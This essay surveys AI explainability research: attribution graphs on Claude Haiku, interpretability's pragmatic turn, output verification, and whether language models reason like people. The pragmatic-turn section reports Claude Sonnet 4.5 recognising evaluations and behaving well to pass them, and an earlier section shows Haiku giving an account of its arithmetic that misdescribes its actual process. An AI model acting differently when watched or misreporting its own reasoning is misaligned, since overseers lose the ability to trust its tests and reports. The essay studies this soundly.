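At school, most people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Haiku's graph for this sum has several parallel pathways. One produces a rough total: features for each number's approximate size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates "the sum is near 92". Another produces the last digit: features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a memorised "6 + 9" entry, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, these pathways favour 95.

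When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the original tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the researchers advise against reading too much into the exact numbers.

A better argument against carrying is that suppressing a last-digit feature left the rough pathway mostly intact. Someone who carries the 1 has to add the ones before settling the tens digit, so disrupting the ones should also disrupt the tens. The last-digit pathway also stayed mostly intact when the researchers suppressed the rough one.

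Lindsey and colleagues then prompted Haiku to explain how it had got 95. Its output described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced how the model produced 95 in this conversational version and found the same kinds of features as before. They think the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training data, and learned to add by a different process.

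Haiku's reply is correct as arithmetic and would help a pupil check the sum. It is also roughly right about the memorised 6 + 9. But it misdescribes how the model found the tens digit, much as the explanations in the random-tree experiment reached correct results by a method that had not produced the answers. Haiku gave this explanation after its answer. If it had written out the carrying first, the graph might have looked different.

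The same "6 + 9" feature also appeared in text that doesn't look like addition. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, because the volume number plus 1959 gives 1995. Replacing this feature with the "9 + 9" feature changed the prediction to 1998.

Internal and stated reasons can also agree. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check. It suggested visual disturbances, and its written rationale mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features representing preeclampsia were active before the word appeared in the text. Suppressing them made the model suggest asking about decreased appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder disorder, the other diagnosis represented in the graph.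 A regulator could use this kind of evidence to support a stated explanation as well as to refute one.

Other cases were less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, with the rationale that the answer would help identify an acute heart condition. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the likelihood of chest pain under the two candidate diagnoses.

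### How much the graphs capture

On the prompt it was built for, the corrected substitute always gives the same output as the original model because the error nodes correct every difference between them, so testing it without error nodes is more informative. In that test, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same most likely token as the original in 50% of cases. The test was fairly hard, since it excluded tokens that the original predicted with over 80% confidence. The largest substitute for Haiku reproduced the MLPs' outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%.

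Ameisen and colleagues also score individual graphs. In one example, sparse features accounted for 80% of the inputs to the important nodes when each node was counted separately. But they could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt, because a path stops when it reaches an error node.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the model's refusal came from.

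Another common cause of failure is that the method doesn't explain attention. Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it answered "B". The graph showed that the model chose B because a feature marking the correct answer was active there, but it showed little else. It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention, which the method had copied without explaining. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention to the graphs by showing which pairs of features lead the model to attend from one position to another.

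The graphs can therefore give good evidence that a mechanism exists but only weak evidence that one doesn't. If an auditor traces a model's refusal of a loan and finds no feature for religion, religion may still have influenced the decision through an error node or the attention weights. Lindsey and colleagues write that in a safety audit their method might catch a problem, but that there is a very significant chance it would miss the computation that matters.

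### Newer models and longer texts

The one-quarter figure applies to Haiku and the tools of early 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic was using attribution graphs on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026) lists them among the practical tools the company used to investigate its behaviour before release. This is evidence that the method can be used on such a model, but not that it succeeds more often.

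Researchers outside the large companies mostly work with smaller open models and short texts. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses the graphs to judge whether generated code is correct. It works with Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and skips prompts longer than 550 characters (roughly 90 words), which would exclude most loan files. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4B, which takes both images and text as input, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

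Reasoning models are harder to explain with graphs because each graph explains one token and takes the preceding text as given. A refusal after three pages of reasoning would need a graph for the word "deny" and others for the passages that led to it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces the work by tracing only selected tokens in the reasoning and combining the results into a compact graph for each sentence.

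### Explaining the substitute instead of the model

Most of these graphs describe a substitute network, and two networks can give the same output by different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In a substitute trained separately for each layer, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other over many layers. Their preferred version lets a feature contribute to all later layers at once, which makes the graph easier to read but hides this back-and-forth. If the original model also uses the back-and-forth, the more readable graph misrepresents its mechanism.

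The main reply is that the interventions take place in the original model, so a change in output from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is a fact about Haiku. Changes to intermediate features are weaker evidence, because the usual procedure holds part of the network fixed, which guarantees some agreement. To test the substitute more generally, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the substitute and the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. A short link in a graph therefore deserves more trust than a long chain of links, unless someone has tested the chain's effect on the output.

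Another reply is to trace effects between the model's own MLP neurons instead of the substitute's features, as *ADAG* (2026) does. *ADAG* still calculates those effects with a linear approximation, but it runs the original network forwards unchanged. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that researchers were wrong to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In a well-known early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them are.

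Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, finds that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and respond predictably. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found neurons clearly worse than sparse features on all their measures, but they selected neurons simply by how active they were. The newer study examines what neurons do within circuits, so the earlier comparison doesn't settle whether neurons are worse. If neurons are as readable as Cammarata thinks, the complaint about substitutes is much weaker.

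### Whose concepts are in the graph?

Even when a model's units are readable, researchers still have to name them. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that the names and boundaries in an attribution graph come largely from the people who make it. Researchers decide that certain features belong together, call the group "Texas", and may then treat "Texas" as a concept they discovered in the model. They base this warning on the work of the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who describes how people impose assumptions on a system and then treat those assumptions as empirical findings.

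In lending, for example, suppose a group of features is active on files that mention irregular income, a recent move or a minority religion. A researcher who looks mainly at files of the first two kinds might label the group "financial instability". The graph would then appear to show cautious lending, and the label would hide the influence of religion, which the applicant was asking about.

Some of the evidence from Anthropic supports the objection. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a "say 'during'" group would combine features that the substitute keeps separate. They also admit that they first mistook the "6 + 9" feature for one meaning "the sum ends in 5" when they judged it from examples of text. They caught the mistake because they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000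 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but the same check isn't possible for loan files because nobody can list every possible one.

But a label also implies predictions, and these can turn out to be false. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions. If "Texas" and "California" had been arbitrary names for unrelated features, swapping the features would probably not have produced "Sacramento". In the lending example, one could add a mention of religion to files with excellent finances and see whether the "financial instability" features became active. The objection is a good reason to test labels against rivals, but it doesn't show that the underlying structure is invented.

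Pafla and colleagues also doubt that such graphs can serve as everyday explanations, because making them takes special tools and expert labour and succeeds for only some prompts. (They give the success rate as about 35%, but Lindsey and colleagues report about 25%.) Pafla and colleagues think an explanation should give people something they can act on and check while they work. The practical objection is strong for a loan applicant, but an engineer investigating a fault may have both the tools and the time.

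### Graphs too large to read

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. After pruning, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Pruning further makes the graph easier to read but leaves more out. In one graph about an acronym, cutting the nodes from 236 to 55 lowered the share of important inputs the graph accounted for from 87% to 70%, and cutting them to 27 lowered it to 58%.

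Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the whole picture in one or two hours. Testing that understanding takes longer. This much work is reasonable for investigating one alarming output, but a lender couldn't do it for every loan it refuses.

Automation could reduce the labour. *ADAG* groups the units by the roles they play in the graph and generates a description of each group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also groups and labels the features automatically. The method was tested on one model and 15 reference graphs, and its grouping ignores where each feature occurs in the network and the prompt. Automatic labels are faster to produce, but the same question arises about whose concepts they are, so they need the same tests.

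*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer with the help of retrieved documents. It finds that correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected graphs than answers it classes as unfaithful. A second model can learn to flag suspect answers from the shape of the graph alone, without anyone reading the graph. The flag gives users a reason to check the answer, but it doesn't explain what went wrong.

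### The pragmatic turn

A detailed account of a mechanism may also be less useful than a much cruder tool. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on its existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers took the difference between the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, treated it as a direction representing awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, a widely studied way of extracting features, did no better than this subtraction.

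*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, uses this case to explain why the team has stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts from a practical problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, presented the change in a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda had earlier told the interviewer Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead.

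One motive was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, on which the team had spent much of 2024. It had expected classifiers built from sparse features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. Another motive was that most interpretability techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, long chains of thought and many actions in complex environments. The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unexpected things, but when researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose instead.

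This is a judgement about where research effort is best spent, and the team says that it can't rule out success for the ambitious programme. It doesn't make internal evidence irrelevant to explanation. The subtraction in Sonnet 4.5 gave a causal explanation of the perfect test results: awareness of being tested had been holding the rate of misbehaviour down. The researchers reached that explanation by changing the model's internal activity, without a graph of the whole process. (They also had to consider whether the subtraction had side effects, a problem for any such intervention.)

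Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's team had shifted from trying to fully understand networks to work that would help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another is that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Both reasons make examining models' internals more important, even if researchers no longer expect a complete account.

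Some newer tools are correspondingly modest. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. The lens averages, over many positions in text, how the network's later activity responds to small changes at a given layer. Their version discards groups of activity that give poor readings, and in their tests it more reliably found the intermediate steps behind a model's answers. They present this as an early result.

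Anthropic had introduced the lens in a July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper mainly found, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. The addition case fits this picture if the rough total and the last digit are part of the automatic processing. A model trained to explain itself better might then still miss them.

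Interest has spread beyond AI laboratories. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a podcast from the finance publication Risk.net, features two quantitative analysts at Barclays who have developed a method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. Monitoring can work with a less complete account of the model than explaining individual decisions can. A bank can act on an incomplete internal warning sign by sending the case to a person, whereas a refused applicant needs to know what counted in their case. Both uses require access to the network's internal activity. A bank has this for an open model that it runs itself, but for a closed model it would usually have to rely on the developer.

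## The case for checking outputs rather than explaining the model

A bank that rents access to a closed model can't trace its circuits, but it can still test what the model does. Some researchers think that neither users nor the people affected by a model's decisions need an explanation of how it works, but they disagree about what should replace one. Some want experts to certify AI systems much as they test medicines. Others want users to know how their colleagues have dealt with a system's advice, or to be able to change the system's rules. Still others ask only that the system be reliable, though one critic of this view replies that people must be able to explain the final decision.

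### Faithful or readable

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly fifty researchers from universities and technology companies, object to after-the-fact explanations that are meant to help users decide how far to trust a model. An explanation that follows the real computation is too complicated for most users, while a simple one leaves out or misstates much of what happened.

There is also a logical argument against explaining a model through a proxy, a simpler second model that imitates the first, as many explanation methods do. If the proxy matched the original completely and people could understand it, they could understand the original too and wouldn't need the proxy. If it doesn't match, someone has to explain how the two are related, which takes a third model, then a fourth, and so on.

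Anyone who wants a complete explanation does face the trade-off, but the regress is less convincing, because a partial explanation can be accurate about the part it covers. A street map leaves out nearly everything about a city, yet you can use it without a second map and check it by walking down the street. The finding from the paired loan files that religion affected Claude's approval rate is also partial, but it is short, readable and faithful about what it covers. It came from running Claude itself, not a proxy.

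One compromise is to keep the explanations and have experts vet them. Afroogh and colleagues reject this because an expert who endorses an unfaithful explanation only lends it authority. Their worry is fair if the expert just judges whether the explanation sounds sensible, but an expert can discover that an explanation is wrong by changing the input and watching the output.

### Testing a model like a medicine

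Their alternative is verification, in which qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real-world results, then certify it for a particular use. The comparison is with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Clinical tests showed it was effective. Patients can't evaluate the pharmacology, but they trust doctors and pharmacists who can evaluate the evidence. Users of AI would rely on experts in the same way.

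To make output checking work, Afroogh and colleagues propose standard tests for each field, panels of expert reviewers, records of accuracy under different conditions, and networks of outside experts who can challenge the results. For AI agents, which choose their own tools and steps, they recommend tamper-resistant logs and rules that software enforces while the agent runs.

The comparison shows that we can know something works without knowing how. But a tablet contains the same compound every time, and doctors prescribe it for known conditions. A language model receives requests that nobody tested, its answers vary between runs, and its developer may replace it with a new version. Afroogh and colleagues themselves mention models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that turned out to detect patterns in hospital workflow instead of signs of the disease. Such a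 model could pass its evaluation in one hospital and fail in another where staff order tests at different times, and someone who knew what it relied on would know to expect that failure.

A lender also has duties to applicants that a drug manufacturer doesn't have to someone with a headache. If the law entitles a refused applicant to reasons, a certificate of good average performance won't supply them. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their proposal: experts have biases, reviews could delay useful systems, powerful interests might capture the panels, and people without access to certified experts could lose out.

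They would still keep attribution methods and the study of internal mechanisms, which they call "model-centered interpretability", as tools for developers to find faults, evaluate safety and steer a model's behaviour. But they object to presenting the results to users as credible justifications for decisions. This is a sensible warning about a raw list of scores, but the developer and the applicant sometimes have the same question. If a test shows that religion affects refusals, and the evidence is good enough for the developer to change the model, it is hard to see why the applicant shouldn't hear about it.

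### What the people around the model know

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, still aim to explain AI, but they look for much of the explanation outside the model and judge it by what its user can do with it. In 2023, on behalf of a schoolboy who wanted help with his homework, they tested ChatGPT by asking it to summarise one of their own papers. It invented the authors' names and gave the paper's framework three dimensions instead of two. The extra dimension was so plausible that one of the real authors almost missed the error. Ehsan and Riedl doubt that knowing what activates a particular neuron would have helped the boy.

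Ehsan and Riedl give the example of Aziz, who sells software with the help of a pricing tool. The tool recommends a price and lists the main factors behind it, such as sales targets and what other clients pay. Aziz offers that price and the client walks out. It would have helped him to know that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendation, and that a director had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. Ehsan and Riedl use the term "social transparency" for information about who did what with a system's advice, when and why. Such information can accompany the output of any system, including one whose workings are hidden. In a study of people who used AI in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare, it helped them judge how far to trust the system.

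Ehsan and Riedl also suggest working at the edges of the model. Software could break a user's question into smaller ones whose answers are easier to check, and wrong answers to those would warn the user that the main answer might be wrong too. Developers could also tell users where a system's assumptions fail, for instance when a system trained on North American data is used in South Asia. Ehsan and Riedl compare this to a map of where the wifi doesn't reach in a house.

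Afroogh et al. see human-centred work of this kind as an attempt to reform a field with faulty foundations. But the argument about proxies doesn't count against notes from colleagues, because those notes aren't a proxy for the model.

A more serious limitation is that social transparency mainly helps someone decide whether to follow advice. A loan officer could learn from colleagues that the model often misreads the income of seasonal workers, and then override some refusals. But the officers would probably not discover the effect of religion, because each sees only one version of each file and the effect is too small to notice in a few dozen cases. Colleagues can also all make the same mistake. Aziz can learn from the 65% figure what other sellers thought of the recommendations, but not whether the recommended prices would have worked.

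### A score that people can change

For Pafla and colleagues, a system is explainable when people can change something and rely on the effect. They illustrate this with an invented clinic that has to decide whether a patient with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic first uses a simple score:

score = 1.0 × (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 × (elevated troponin) + 0.5 × (age over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-cardiac cause)

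An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. Each item in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if not. The clinic fast-tracks anyone who scores at least 2.

A nurse enters the details of a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG and no clear non-cardiac cause. The troponin result is still pending, so it counts as 0. When it comes back elevated, she changes only that field. The first two rows of the table show the effect, and the other two show the same rule applied to further changes.

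| Patient's file | Score | Fast-track? |
|---|---|---|
| Troponin pending | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | No |
| Troponin elevated | 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 | Yes |
| Troponin elevated, but patient aged 65 or under | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 | Yes |
| Troponin elevated, but clear non-cardiac cause | 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 | No |

A doctor asks why the patient is on the fast track, and the nurse cites the ECG and the troponin. Her answer is correct and leaves out nothing that mattered, because those two items are enough to reach the threshold without counting the patient's age.

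Later the clinic adds a chatbot. Given the same information, it recommends the fast track, citing age and the ECG and treating troponin as uncertain. The doctor asks what would reverse the recommendation, and the chatbot replies that a normal troponin result together with a less worrying ECG could. Asked about changing only the troponin from elevated to normal, it replies that this depends on the overall picture, but that the recommendation would still lean towards the fast track. When the nurse enters the elevated result, the recommendation and the rationale both shift, but the staff can't tie the shift to a defined effect of that field, whereas with the score they know in advance that the field is worth exactly one point.

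The dialogue is invented, so it doesn't show how often real chatbots behave this way. Pafla and colleagues accept that a chatbot may happen to describe the effect of a change correctly, but they object that nothing guarantees it. The staff could check the description by running the chatbot many times with only the troponin result altered, though they would have to test each patient's file separately.

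The example also shows that a rule can be explainable in this sense without being good. A clinic could add a point for large feet, and the staff could predict and explain every decision. Someone still has to check the rule against what happens to patients.

Pafla and colleagues limit their claim to open-ended chat, and think that larger models could meet their standard if the models kept a record that users could inspect and edit. For example, a lender could have a language model copy the figures from an applicant's documents into a form, then use a fixed scoring rule to decide on the loan. The applicant could correct a wrong income and see the effect. This would work less well for fields that call for judgement, such as "stability of employment", because a sentence about religion in the documents might influence the model's entry.

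Another of their examples concerns a waiting room where patients hold numbered tickets. The screen calls 7, then 9, then 31, and the queue starts to break up. An AI assistant displays a message that urgent cases have priority, with a list of factors, but people keep arguing. A clerk restores order by announcing that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that number 10 will follow. She tells people what will happen next without describing the assistant's computation, and they will soon see whether she was right.

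### Reliable without being understood

Reliabilism, a theory in philosophy, supports trusting systems we don't understand. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek adapted the theory to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), calling their version computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma applied it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that its doses are right, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

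The evidence for reliability comes from outside the calculation. Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators from the work on simulations:

- tests of the system against known solutions and experimental data;
- checks that its results don't depend on some quirk of the model;
- the past successes and failures of similar methods;
- the judgement of experts.

They doubt that transparency could replace these indicators, because a heatmap comes from a second algorithm that may be just as opaque as the first. But they would accept transparency as an additional one.

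High accuracy alone doesn't make a system reliable in their sense. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained on about 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Durán still considers it unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects that with the shape of a face.

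This is a good reason to reject the network, but it depends on knowing that the network used only faces. A language model is given the whole loan file, and a lending expert who doesn't know which parts influence the model's output can't judge whether accepted knowledge supports relying on them. Applying Durán's standard to a language model may first require finding out what its outputs depend on, for instance with paired files or attribution, in which case checking reliability would include some causal explanation.

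Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable system reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the result and put safety first. Choosing what to do requires a judgement about which risks are acceptable, and Durán and Jongsma want people to make that judgement.

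### Accurate advice and bad decisions

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) argues that reliability doesn't settle whether we should use an opaque system for important decisions. Even if only outcomes matter, an accurate model may not improve them, because a person usually decides what to do with its output. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people who had help from a system that was 86% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without help. Those with help did no better because they mostly kept their first answers. People can also follow a good system so readily that they miss its errors.

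Outcomes also depend on correcting mistakes afterwards. An applicant may accept every fact in the file but disagree with how the lender weighed them, and can't argue the point without knowing how that was done. Developers will find it harder to fix a specific fault if they don't know why the model failed. Buijsman adds that people should be able to speak up for themselves and plan their lives around the rules that affect them, whether or not this improves the results.

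These arguments show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explaining the model would solve the problem. Buijsman concedes that attribution scores and similar explanations have done little to improve people's decisions in most experiments, but replies that they haven't given people much understanding of the models either. That may be so, but then the benefits of a real explanation of an opaque model are still largely unproven.

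Buijsman therefore requires an explanation of the decision instead, and recommends giving opaque models roles in which a person can explain the decision without mentioning the model. One system for diagnosing sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, so doctors can base their decision on test results they understand. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, an AI system and a radiologist examined the images independently, and a patient went for further tests if either raised a concern. At one health insurer, a model approves claims that score highly enough. Staff decide the others without its help, so a person can explain every rejection.

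A lender could copy the insurer, but this might hide discrimination. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two religious groups with the same finances. The model approves 640 from one group and 600 from the other, leaving 360 and 400 for the staff. If the staff refuse half of these, they refuse 180 people in the first group and 200 in the second. Each of those 200 people can get an honest explanation from the person who refused the loan, but none of the explanations will mention religion, because the difference arose when the model chose which applications to approve.

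The lender can discover this by comparing approval rates. Buijsman discusses an argument by Krishnan that such statistics are enough to identify bias without explaining the model, and in this case they are. But someone has to collect them for approvals as well as refusals. None of the 200 could learn from them whether the model would have approved their own application if they had belonged to the other group.

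### When an output can be checked on its own

A mathematical proof is the clearest example of an output that we can trust without knowing where it came from. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, a program checks that every step follows from earlier steps or stated assumptions according to fixed rules. If the checker accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from the assumptions, whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a program that tries steps at random. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads checked their theorem about unstable attribution rankings this way.

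Afroogh and colleagues say that a system that was always right would need no explanation in practice. Proof checking works even when the system is much less reliable. A model could write nine bad proofs for every good one, and the checker would reject the nine. A reliabilist can accept this too, because the reliable process is the model and the checker together. Confidence in a proof comes from checking the proof itself, whereas confidence in a particular dose from dose-AI comes from the system's general record.

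Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses what they meant. For example, any claim about every whole number that is both greater than 5 and less than 5 is true, because there are no such numbers. Checking the proof also doesn't show how the model found it, whether the idea came from someone else's work, or whether the model will solve the next problem. A mathematician can study the proof to learn why the theorem is true, but a long formal proof may be hard to learn from.

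Most outputs can't be checked completely. Tests for a computer program cover only the cases someone thought of. To check a summary of a paper thoroughly, you have to read the paper, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A lender eventually learns whether the applicants it approves repay their loans, but it never learns whether the ones it refuses would have repaid.

Even if the applicant would certainly have defaulted on the loan, as the model predicted, religion may still have influenced the refusal. Unlike the validity of a proof, the fairness of a refusal depends partly on what led to it, so checking only whether the prediction was correct can't establish that the refusal was fair.

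## Whether language models reason like people, and what would follow

The argument against attribution starts from the premise that language models now reason as people do. This can be a claim about ability, meaning that models solve problems people can solve only by reasoning. It can also be a claim about behaviour, meaning that models make the mistakes people make and find the same problems hard, or about process, meaning that a model reaches its answer in much the way a person would. The computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s had the ability without the process, because it won by searching through far more positions than any person could consider. An actor playing a mathematician can pause where a mathematician would without being able to solve the problem.

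### Ability

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* asked OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck whether outside software, such as the proof checker Lean, had helped. Bubeck replied that people don't use Lean when they reason, and that the model hadn't needed it either. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and longtime critic of loose talk about AI reasoning, disputes the usual explanation of the result, though not the result itself.

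Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think that reasoning models do reason, because they write out steps, test them, correct themselves and learn something from their own text, which a parrot doesn't do. They want to replace the question of whether this reasoning is human-like with the question of whether it is human-level. They expect it to be brittle in ways that human reasoning isn't, because the models lack common sense and experience of the world. Their view therefore supports the premise that models reason like people only if that premise is about ability.

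The ability is also uneven. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles. In each, the solver sees three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to ten new grids. The best of the open models they tested got 63% of the grids right, with 83% on puzzles about finding a centre and 33% on puzzles about counting. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If the best model's correct answers had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have completed only about 1% of the puzzles (0.63 to the tenth power), so it had probably found the rule for some of them. On many others it got some grids right and some wrong, although the same rule applied to all ten.

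### The same mistakes

People judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these two examples:

- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.
- All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects.

Both arguments have the same invalid form, but the first is much easier to accept. Psychologists call this belief bias. It is one of several content effects, in which the subject matter of a problem changes how well people handle its logic.

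*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compares people with five language models on newly written problems that keep the logic fixed and vary the content. On simple comparisons ("If puddles are bigger than seas, then…"), people and models did well whatever the content. On syllogisms like the two above, both did better when the believable answer was also the logical one. Problems that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even after allowing for the type of content.

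A third task gave a more mixed result. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule you have to turn over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show drinks and ages. Realistic rules helped the models too, but the larger models did better than people overall, and their errors followed a different pattern.

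Those models are now several generations old, and belief bias seems to fade as models improve. Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models. On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under two points in the strongest models and 46.9 points in one of the weaker ones.

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* had earlier found a similar pattern when it compared people and models on 150 trick questions. For example, if a colony doubles every day and fills its space in 60 days, on which day was the space half full? The answer is day 59, but 30 is tempting. The earliest models gave odd answers, later ones gave the tempting answer as people do, and ChatGPT mostly avoided it.

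On these tests the better reasoners are less like us, which is a problem for anyone who says that reasoning models in particular reason as we do. This pattern doesn't hold for every bias, though. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* studied agents choosing among options presented in a way that favours one of them, such as with a preselected default. More reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to the nudge, but going from minimal to low reasoning effort raised GPT-5's costs nearly thirtyfold. A company that wants to save money may therefore run a model in the setting where nudges affect it most.

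### The same problems are hard

De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared effort instead of errors. They gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in each model's chain of thought, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. The problems that took people longer also took more tokens. For DeepSeek's R1, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report an average correlation of 0.57 among problems of the same kind and a correlation of 0.97 among the averages for the different kinds, where 1 is a perfect match. The second number is striking, but it is calculated from only seven points, one for each kind of problem.

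A model might just have learned which problems *look* hard. An argument with "some" and "not" is usually harder than one with "all", and a model could write more about it just because of those words. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, therefore used stories without such markers. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The question is whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The phone explains the ending better, but the form of the question doesn't indicate that.

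Arthur timed 120 people on 160 of these items. After allowing for the length of the text, the correlations between people's times and the token counts of seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, so token counts accounted for between 5% and 30% of the variation in people's times. People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time on items it got wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing. But DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, also showed a correlation (0.20), and the difference between that and R1's correlation of 0.33 could have been due to chance.

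The match between the number of tokens reasoning models generate and the time people take doesn't extend to everything people find hard. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used tasks with invented words and found no general correspondence between the two, although o4-mini did show one.

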